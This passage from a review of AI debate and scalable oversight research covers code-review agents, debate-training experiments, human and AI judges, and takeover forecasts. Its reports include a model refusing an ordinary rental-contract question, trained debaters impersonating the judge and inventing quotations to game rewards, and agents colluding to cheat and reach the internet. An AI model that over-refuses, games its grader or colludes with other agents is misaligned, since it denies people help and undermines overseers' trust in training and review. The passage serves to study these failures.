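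Anthropic's 2025 recommendations grouped these games with debate because both set AI systems against each other, in the hope that the only stable outcome is for models to do their best. But the training needs correct answers to decide which prover to reward, so it can't by itself settle a question whose answer nobody knows. It also doesn't repair recursive debate, because a person or a small verifier has to read the complete solution. Kirchner later moved to Anthropic and worked on both of its studies of automated researchers.

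### OpenAI's move into everyday code review

OpenAI proposed AI-assisted review in its 2022 plan and has more recently described using it daily. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that coding systems now produce more code than people can thoroughly check, and that some of its flaws might be intentional. Their automated reviewer is one of several safeguards, along with monitoring a model's reasoning, actions and activations.

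In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer checked every internal pull request (a proposed change to the company's code). More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. This is good evidence that the reviewer is useful, but it doesn't show how many serious flaws it missed, because developers react only to the comments it makes. The reviewer did much better when it could see the whole code repository instead of only the proposed change. It was also part of the same Codex model that wrote the code, which could give the writer and the reviewer similar blind spots. The talk also covers the risks that developers will rely too much on the reviewer and that models will learn to game its checks.

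In April 2026, OpenAI went further and let a reviewing model make some decisions in place of the user. Its coding agents work in a sandbox that limits what they can change. Previously, users had to either approve frequent requests to act outside it or give the agent full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent approves or denies these requests.

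A critic, like a debater, helps a person judge, but auto-review makes the decision while the person is away. It therefore changes the human role more than CriticGPT did. A developer could train such a reviewer through debate, but OpenAI describes a product in which one agent checks another.

OpenAI also supports outside alignment research, including UK AISI's Alignment Project. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has used the company's alignment research blog to call for stronger safeguards and international coordination as AI becomes more capable.

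| Publication | Type | Debate's job | Obfuscated arguments | Main approach described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and NYU, 2023 | Research agenda | Get answers people can trust | Addressed by allowing undecided debates | Debate with a trained human judge |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | Suggestions to researchers | One way to improve a flawed reward | Absent from the discussion of debate | Many research directions |
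| Hubinger, November 2025 | Researcher's own assessment | None | Not mentioned | Human review now, nine directions for research |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Experiment | None as an oversight method | Not mentioned | Agents that improve weak-to-strong training |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Company plan | One of three ways to help evaluators | Not mentioned | Recursive reward modelling |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Experiments | Related methods without back-and-forth | Not the target | Critics and prover-verifier games |
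| OpenAI, 2025–26 | Tools in use | None in the review step | Not the target | AI review of code and agents' actions |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Company plan | Prototype of amplified oversight | Listed as an open problem | Better training, backed by monitoring |

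## What training and testing debaters has shown

Google DeepMind wants debate to produce better models, so the most relevant experiments train debaters on a judge's verdicts and then check whether the model's answers improve. Few researchers had tried this before 2026. Most had let existing models debate and counted how often a judge picked the right side.

The results before 2025 were mixed. The usual test (explained in Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*) used questions about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters could show the judge verified quotations. For comparison, researchers used consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of debate between people did not significantly help human judges. A year later, Michael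 and colleagues found that debate did help when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. AI debaters had improved by the time of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), which reported gains, with human judges doing better than AI ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) then found that training models to win debates made a judge more accurate. But some of the benefit in these tests probably came from debaters passing on parts of the hidden story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also covered tasks where the judge could see everything, and found smaller and less consistent gains.

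### Training against a weaker judge

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's work during training. The trained model then tends to learn which wrong answers its grader accepts, a form of reward hacking. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same problem when a model trains on its own verdicts.

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether training with debate would reduce this problem. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

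1. The model, playing Alice, gets a maths problem like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school contest, and writes a solution.
2. The same model, playing Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
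4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to earn more in both roles.

A second set of runs left out Bob, and the judge graded Alice's solution alone. Another run replaced the judge with an answer key, to show roughly how well the model could do with perfect grading. In all the other runs, Kenton and colleagues used the key only to measure results, because they wanted to imitate a future in which an older model supervises the training of its stronger successor. The judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model they trained started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

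Accuracy on the held-out problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap between the judge and the key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

The gap is narrow because the judge alone had already raised accuracy by about six points. This makes the percentage sensitive to small changes, and the 77.3% comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the percentage would be 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The evidence that debate's peak was higher at all is stronger, since it comes from four runs with Bob and three without. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that it was higher at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

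After accuracy peaked, it stayed near that level with Bob, but without Bob it fell while the reward kept rising. These later results matter more because, on tasks with no answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and might keep training until the model is much worse.

The judge also stayed reliable for much longer with Bob. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

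MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1. Suppose three quarters of Alice's answers are right and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. It agrees with the answer key 72.5% of the time, but its MCC is 0 because its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

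Without Bob, Alice's main trick was to write remarks as if they came from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Some of debate's steadiness may come from slower learning. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. A model that changes more slowly takes longer to learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses. But Alice's accuracy did plateau, and at a higher level. The researchers also matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both players improved at first, but after about 40% of the training steps neither was clearly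 gaining on the other. UK AISI's safety case needs such evidence to show that training has stopped improving the debaters, although this evidence can't show that they play as well as possible.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on their length, critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues explain in their summary of the work that the judge favoured longer text and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The reward couldn't train Alice to be right when she lost whether she was right or wrong.

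To prevent this, the researchers told Bob to write no more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced his reward if he went over. He could still reason privately for as long as he liked. Results were similar with all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

His short critiques still disappointed the researchers. He often found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and used capital letters to insist that a solution had a catastrophic flaw. In most runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because conceding reduced his reward.

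Kenton and colleagues can tolerate some of this because they discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They want him to attack every solution as hard as he can, even if he sometimes lies, so that Alice learns to write solutions that survive. They are more concerned about the word limit, because it may prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. A critic of a long research paper might need 150 words just to describe where a problem is. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

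Two methods without an opponent did worse than the judge alone. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, Alice learned to exploit the judge faster. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

The researchers also tried a weaker judge, with no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its verdict. Against this judge, Bob regularly invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. This fits the idea that debate matters most to a judge who can't solve the problem alone, but both players were also using worse tactics by then.

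In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy was about the same as usual. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a misaligned aim a model has learned.

### Why other 2026 studies disagree

Wells and colleagues trained debaters on maths at about the same time, and their debaters exploited the judge more. Their model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to criticise solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

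A model can keep improving under such a judge. If the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, right answers still receive five times as much reward on average. The training signal disappears only if the critic gets the judge to reject every answer, which may be close to what happened in Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues' problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement, which Kenton and colleagues consider artificial. When there are few real mistakes to find, a critic may do better by making some up. But Google DeepMind's critics also exploited their judge until the researchers capped the critiques, so the two experiments agree more than their main conclusions suggest.

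Gould and colleagues generated many solutions and critiques and selected the ones that did best with the judge, which approximates training but takes less compute. Adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the strongest critiques improved accuracy only slightly more. These results seem to conflict with Google DeepMind's preliminary finding that a fixed critic was no better than having no critic.

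The difference may arise because selection can choose only among things the model already writes, while training can gradually build up a habit that was rare at the start, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic may handle ordinary mistakes well enough but be unable to adapt to a new trick. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same models and problems.

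In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also tested models without training them. They used five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. A proposer gave a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

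Compared with a proposer arguing alone, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for a pair of Qwen models on code, 14.0 for a pair of Gemini models on logic, and 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge. When the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, the Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points, and the other two pairs showed no significant change. A reader objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge who says yes and no about equally often. The researchers recalculated with balanced accuracy, which doesn't have this problem, and the three pairs still improved by 13 to 14 points.

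Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. In one pair, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution itself fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. The researchers tested only five pairs, so they treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

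Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. Further rounds added nothing to the gain from the critic's opening message, so one good critique may be enough for grading a finished answer. But Elasky and colleagues measured the judge only once, before any model had learned to exploit it. The main benefit Google DeepMind found appeared over the course of training, so a test of this kind would miss it.

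### Human judges and AI judges

All these experiments used AI judges, but debate was originally meant to help people. In October, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges, with 507 human participants and more than 75,000 judgments by AI models.

Researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about technologies that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that it funded early research into them and then lost interest. A judge picked a statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

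In the debate group, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which would fit 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after it. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final nine-point difference between the groups could easily be chance at this sample size, and the debate group had started lower. The study is therefore better evidence that debate moved people towards the truth than that it left them more accurate than consultancy would have. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

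| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title overstates these results. Most of the AI judges already knew the facts, so debate had little to correct. To make their position more like the people's, Carro and colleagues instructed them to start with a true or a false belief about each topic, which brought their initial accuracy down to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significant changes, but did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's. Even these results are hard to interpret, because a model that keeps a false belief may only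 be following its instructions.

The study shows that whether debate helps or does harm can depend on the choice of AI judge. Reading debates lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, to roughly the level of guessing. Adding more judges didn't reliably help. When copies of the same model discussed a case, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

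Manipulative arguments can sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the 68 debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The manipulation moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but that estimate alone was too uncertain to establish an effect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical manipulative argument might have less effect.

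The order of speaking seemed to matter more. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Across both orders, they were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In 2020, the OpenAI team had wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, and neither study came close. Both studies used short debates with untrained judges, though. Liu and colleagues also found that people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time.

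### Recursive debate and obfuscation remain untested

None of the larger experiments used recursive debate or a prover-estimator protocol. In each one, the judge read the complete argument, whereas the theory is about arguments too large for a judge to read in full.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, using small Llama models, mostly with one billion parameters. A stronger model judged the final subclaim in place of a person. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

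Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't give models a training signal they can learn from, and that scale isn't the only reason. Their evidence is weak. Their largest model had eight billion parameters and trained for only 120 rounds, and they kept the debates shallow to save computation. If a prover can't write relevant subclaims, training it doesn't show whether the rewards favour honest ones. They also trained the estimator on the stronger model's verdicts about individual subclaims, which developers wouldn't have for questions that nobody can check.

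| Study | Did the debaters train? | Recursive debate? | Tasks built to allow obfuscation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Yes | No | No |
| Wells and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Gould and colleagues | No, selection only | No | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Carro and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Guan and Hou | Yes, but they learned little | Yes, prover-estimator | No |

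Obfuscated arguments appeared in 2020 on tasks that nobody had designed to produce them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider them a likely result of training in some settings. But a contest solution leaves a debater little room for an obfuscated argument, because it is short and Bob can usually work out whether it is wrong. Google DeepMind trained Bob on the answer key to judge Alice's solutions, and Bob learned to do so reasonably well. Elasky and colleagues say that the obfuscation problem doesn't directly apply to their protocol, because the protocol lacks the structure and the differences in computing power that the theory assumes.

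One of Google DeepMind's side experiments looks a little like the 2020 obfuscated arguments problem. The researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong, and he improved only slowly. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would also know the right verdict but be unable to prove it. Kenton and colleagues suspect instead that the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely, but they have not investigated the cause.

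Every study also used questions with known answers. Google DeepMind wants to move on to tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research. It suggests training small models and having a more powerful model, kept out of training, check the results. This would reveal errors that the small judge misses and the powerful model catches, but not errors that both miss.

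## Why researchers weigh these paths differently

Nearly everyone who works on debate accepts that obfuscated arguments are a real problem, and hardly anyone claims to have solved it. Researchers choose different paths mostly because they disagree about four things: whether important claims have sturdy arguments, whether training produces the behaviour that a theorem describes, whether people can supervise a model without looking inside it, and how much time is left. The table shows what each path needs. It includes automated alignment research, which people on several of the other paths now rely on.

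| Path | Sturdy arguments | Training | Looking inside the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's heuristic explanations | Only for judging which outputs are bad | An algorithm must find the explanation, perhaps while the network trains | The whole method | If it fails, Christiano thinks this may be clear in 6 to 12 months |
| New debate protocols | Needed wherever people judge the last step | Must reach honest play | Perhaps needed to detect exploration hacking | Recursive debate between capable models is still untested |
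| Debate as one safeguard | Helpful, but other safeguards may cover some gaps | Must improve the model on average | A separate check | Developers could add it soon |
| Automated alignment research | Needed if people use debate to check the results | Must produce agents whose mistakes people can find | Depends on what the agents discover | Must succeed before people lose control |

### Do the important questions have sturdy arguments?

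Li and colleagues' limit means that no protocol with only black-box access to human judgment can efficiently check a long, fragile argument. The usefulness of debate therefore depends on how common sturdy arguments are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most claims about the real world have sturdy arguments. Christiano has doubted since 2020 that many important decisions have them, and Barnes thinks it possible but unproven.

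Irving is closer to the doubters than his work on prover-estimator debate might suggest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026, a year after that protocol came out, he said that researchers "don't have a good solution" to obfuscated arguments. He described a model that is good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, so the wrong side wins by default when the evidence against it is what matters. He thinks any scalable oversight method, including amplification and Constitutional AI, could hit this problem once models are too strong for people to supervise reliably, so developers would not escape the risk by switching from debate to one of those methods.

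Many safety claims are fragile. For example, the claim that none of a program's 1,000 modules contains a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, is false if even one module does, so its fractional block sensitivity is 1,000. If exactly one module is bad, checking one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The claim that at most 50 modules have poor documentation is less fragile. If 10 modules do, the claim becomes false only if at least 41 of the other 990 do too, so its sensitivity is 990/41, or about 24. The second claim is far easier to check, but a developer who fears sabotage needs to know whether the first is true.

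Sometimes the developer can make the system sturdier instead of the argument. If an attacker had to compromise at least 20 modules to do any harm, the claim that the program is safe would have a sensitivity of 1,000/20 = 50. Other safeguards can therefore make debate easier, because the debate is then about whether the program has enough flaws to matter rather than whether it has any.

There is little evidence on how common each kind of claim is. Irving wrote in a forum discussion that experiments since 2020 have lacked the statistical power to detect the obfuscated arguments problem, and that he wants datasets built to test for it.

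A direct test would use questions whose answers the researchers know and the judge doesn't, such as whether a codebase contains a flaw they planted. Debaters would look for the least sensitive argument for the true answer, and the researchers would calculate its sensitivity. If most results were below 10, debate would be useful for many questions. High results would be harder to interpret, since a better debater might have found a less sensitive argument.

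### What is a theorem about equilibria worth?

The theorems show how honest debaters can win, but they don't show that training will make debaters honest. Google DeepMind has mostly studied this question by training debaters and measuring the results. In its August experiment, it improved a model using a protocol that none of these theorems covers.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, see a fundamental tension between persuasion and honesty in debate, because debate gives models an incentive to persuade the judge. A good theorem shows that the most persuasive strategy at equilibrium is also the honest one, but until the debaters reach equilibrium, the most persuasive strategy may still be dishonest.

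Irving's case for theory goes back to a disagreement with Dario Amodei in 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI. As Irving tells it, Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected a sudden change when models passed human level, because none of the training data would come from above that level.

His distrust comes partly from Sparrow, a chatbot that he and others trained at DeepMind around 2022. It had learned to answer factual questions without being racist, but when the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that a far more capable model would surely apply the rule to poems too. Irving replied that Anthropic's Claude Fable had just refused to help with a question about his rental contract, apparently taking it for a cyberattack. The refusal shows that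 strong models still generalise in odd ways, but it is weaker evidence than the poems because Fable's mistake was to be too careful.

The gap between best play and what a program learns is clearer in Go. If developers train a Go program only against one weak opponent, it learns moves that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, who used to play at about amateur 1-dan, says his own game gets worse when he plays too many weak opponents. He also recalls that AlphaGo's developers at one point had a version that looked superhuman against copies of itself and then lost to a person, so they adjusted the training and tried again. In debate, too, the judge and the opponent a model trains with determine what it learns, regardless of the theorem about perfect play.

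Irving wants Resolution to find out more about this before superintelligent models exist, or as he puts it, to "buy the future". AI companies mostly do so by studying the strongest models they can train, which are still not superintelligent. Researchers can also design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle they expect later. Another option is to model a superintelligent system mathematically, as a large collection of good heuristics, and try to prove that an oversight protocol works on it. Irving says nobody can do this yet, even in a toy setting. The existing debate theorems don't meet his standard because they assume sturdy arguments and barely cover training.

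Resolution would give a company fairly modest help. It would describe an obstacle, one algorithm that fails because of it and another that doesn't, and support this with a proof or a small experiment. The company would still have to tune the better algorithm and test whether the result held for its own models.

One project he has in mind is to map the training runs of a small model. Researchers would save perhaps 1,000 versions of the model along different runs and mark the points where a run could turn towards good or bad behaviour. They could then test which algorithms lead to good outcomes and look for signs that a run is approaching one of these points.

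Theorems are more useful for ruling methods out than for showing that they will work. More training will not produce honesty in a game with no honest equilibrium, but even if one exists, developers still have to train models to reach it, and current models are poorly suited to testing whether that is possible. Irving said in June that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays and the exchange falls apart after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. If each round had a 5% chance of going astray, a five-round debate would stay on course 77% of the time, but the 40-round debate about the primes up to a trillion would do so only 13% of the time.

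Once models can sustain longer arguments, researchers could train several debaters on the same recursive protocol, starting some from an honest model and others from one trained to deceive. If they all became honest, that would be good evidence that the protocol's incentives work in practice. If the deceptive ones stayed deceptive, the model's character before debate training would matter as much as the protocol.

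### Can people supervise a model from its outputs alone?

Christiano wants to look inside models because two models can agree on every answer people can check and differ on the rest. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more willing to train a model on judgments of its outputs, and would reserve some activation-reading tools for a separate check.

Irving doesn't trust a model's written reasoning to show how it reached its answer, and he says people's explanations have the same problem. When someone asks him a question, he often has the answer before the reasons, which he comes up with as he talks. On a hike, he ducks under a branch by reflex and then constructs a memory of seeing the branch and ducking. A model may likewise guess an answer and write a convincing justification afterwards.

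Justifications made up afterwards are a bigger problem for monitoring than for debate. A monitor reads the reasoning to find out what the model is doing, so a made-up justification can mislead it. A debate judge has to decide whether the reasons are good, and they may be good even if the debater found the answer in some other way.

Resolution hopes to understand a model's heuristics through its personas, which are groups of traits that tend to occur together. For example, researchers including Owain Evans found that when they trained a model to write insecure code without saying so, it also began to praise dictators. If developers understood such links and could preserve them during training, they might guide the behaviour of models well past human level by controlling a few traits.

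However, heavy training can damage this structure. Irving describes work by David Africa at UK AISI in which training a model to be consistent could make its written reasoning harder to read. In a separate paper, a lighter training method avoided the problem. Debate protocols also penalise inconsistent answers, so developers would have to check for the same side effect.

How much the debaters' outputs leave out depends on what the supervisor needs to know. Suppose both debaters know that a plan is dangerous. If they know it from a chain of reasons, an honest debater can lay out that chain for the judge. If they know it only from a learned pattern, the honest debater may have nothing to show, but a tool that reads activations might still detect the danger.

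Researchers could test this by planting a subtle pattern in a large dataset and training a model to predict from it, so that the model's predictions rely on something it can't explain. One judge would see a debate about new examples, and another would see the same debate along with readings of the debaters' activations. If the second judge did no better, the case for examining activations would be weaker than Christiano thinks. If the second judge did much better, researchers would need to repeat the test after rewarding the debaters for producing reassuring readings.

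Good behaviour in today's models may not carry over to later ones. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but was still very worried about future models.

### The Yudkowsky–Irving debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more pessimistic than the people on any of these paths. In August 2026 he and Irving debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject. According to gustaf's transcript, Yudkowsky's first belief was that aligning superintelligence is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signaled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution's work might help, before examining scalable oversight in depth.

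Yudkowsky had set out his general position a year earlier with colleagues in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025). They argue that a superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if researchers build one with anything like current methods, but think an aggressive enough response from governments could still prevent it.

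If they are right about goals, a debater trained to win might try to win by any means. A commenter on MIRI's earlier conversation *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) made this objection, arguing that a debater that plans hard enough to win will think of escaping and hacking the judge, and that one that doesn't plan like that won't be capable enough to make a decisive difference to AI risk.

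Shah replied that people are very capable without trying to win in this all-out sense, and that AI might stay like people in this respect until it could help govern AI or do better alignment research than humans. Shah described this as a way humanity might get lucky and did not recommend it as a plan. For debate with no additional safeguards, Shah put the chance of disaster at perhaps 30%, but called that number very unstable and found 50% plausible too. The commenter later conceded that the choice was too stark, since an AI might try to win while respecting the spirit of the rules.

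Shah has also given a reason to worry less about what training produces, and Reed put it to Irving. Shah's argument is that developers will mostly train models on tasks that last a week, or a month at most, and nobody can take over the world in that time, so training won't teach models to try. Irving called this "a completely wrong argument" because it confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A five-year plan can consist of 260 week-long tasks, and a model that can outline the plan in a week and carry out each task in a week may be able to complete it. Irving accepted that models might turn out to be too poor at long-term planning, but he would regard that as luck.

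Irving therefore agrees with much of Yudkowsky's picture. He thinks the usual argument that capable planners will seek power and resources is basically right, and he wants AI companies to slow down now. His hope depends on alignment not having to be very precise. A model that starts close enough to good behaviour might help supervise its own further training, correcting mistakes and moving closer to that behaviour. Irving said in June that "we're not going to make it" if developers have to hit an exact target.

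Irving also has some faith in rivalry. He gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who as US Senate majority leader could decide when to hold a vote. Johnson watched senators come and go and called the vote when enough of his supporters were in the chamber. An equally shrewd opponent could have exposed the tactic, and the Senate could have changed the rule. AI developers can give a model such an opponent from the start and watch the model far more closely than anyone could watch Johnson.

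Debate works only if the two debaters want different things, and two copies of a misaligned model may want the same thing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year's events, describes swarms of AI agents at OpenAI that worked together to cheat on tasks and get access to the internet. The incident makes collusion between debaters harder to dismiss, because the agents cooperated against their developers' wishes. It doesn't show that debaters would collude, since nobody had trained those agents to compete for a judge's verdict.

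The training maps that Irving wants to make could provide evidence on whether good behaviour corrects itself. If small models returned to good behaviour after researchers pushed them away from it, his hope would look more reasonable. This self-correction would still have to hold above human level, where Irving thinks it might change.

### How much time is left, and who will do the research?

Irving and Christiano both think superintelligence could arrive soon. In June, Irving's most likely date was two to three years away, though he said it could take ten. In November, Christiano put the chance of it arriving within a year at about one in three if development didn't slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), having recently joined OpenAI's board. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was more like 10% than 1%, and well above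 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

Other forecasters differ on whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agree that the world needs a plan that makes sense whether or not this happens.

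A developer with only a year could add debate to its existing training but couldn't wait for a good theory of how networks learn. With ten years, the theory might be ready in time. Christiano's forecasts seem to leave little time for such a theory, but he pursues ARC's work on it as a long shot, in case existing methods stop working.

People can also change how much time there is. Irving thinks an agreement among fewer than ten people, such as the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders, could slow development. Even a pause of several months might let developers use a safer algorithm that takes two to ten times as much computation. Christiano argues that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he fears that China could steal a superintelligent system, and that companies would no longer be able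 to slow down if they saw their models going wrong.

A pause would also weaken Christiano's 2021 counterexample to debate, in which an honest system had only slightly more computation than a dishonest one. With ten times the computation, AI assistants could teach people more of what the model had learned, though perhaps still not enough.

According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This is consistent with his guess that existing methods will probably work until AI is broadly superhuman, since they could still fail after that. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion.

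Several approaches that are each unlikely to work can have good odds together. If three independent approaches each had a 30% chance of working, there would be a 66% chance that at least one did. Resolution's portfolio depends on this kind of reasoning. But like layered safeguards, the approaches could share a weakness, such as relying on an AI's good behaviour to carry over past human level. People also have to recognise which approach has worked.

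Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can do this reliably if AI has done the research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they criticize a plan in which AI agents help build a safety case for each new generation of agents and do more of the research each time. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take over primary responsibility. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could convince researchers that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

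The problem is fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe, or which lines of research deserve more resources. Human researchers make undetected mistakes in these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI agent's mistakes to be harder to find.

Irving adds that mistakes in alignment do more harm than mistakes in making AI capable. In his example, 20% of new superhuman models turn out weak and 20% take over the world. A developer who notices that a model is weak can train another, but can't try again after a takeover. At that rate, the chance of getting through five generations without a takeover is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This is why he thinks trial and error could keep improving AI's abilities past human level without making it safe.

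The best evidence for automation comes from problems that a benchmark can score. Anthropic's automated researchers found methods that reduced all ten of the alignment failures they worked on. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that this success may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, citing Bowkis and colleagues. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study checked for damage only to the models' mathematics, college-level knowledge and ability to follow instructions.

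The human participants in that study were respectable competition, since all 28 had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on the failure in question. But researchers at a leading AI company, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

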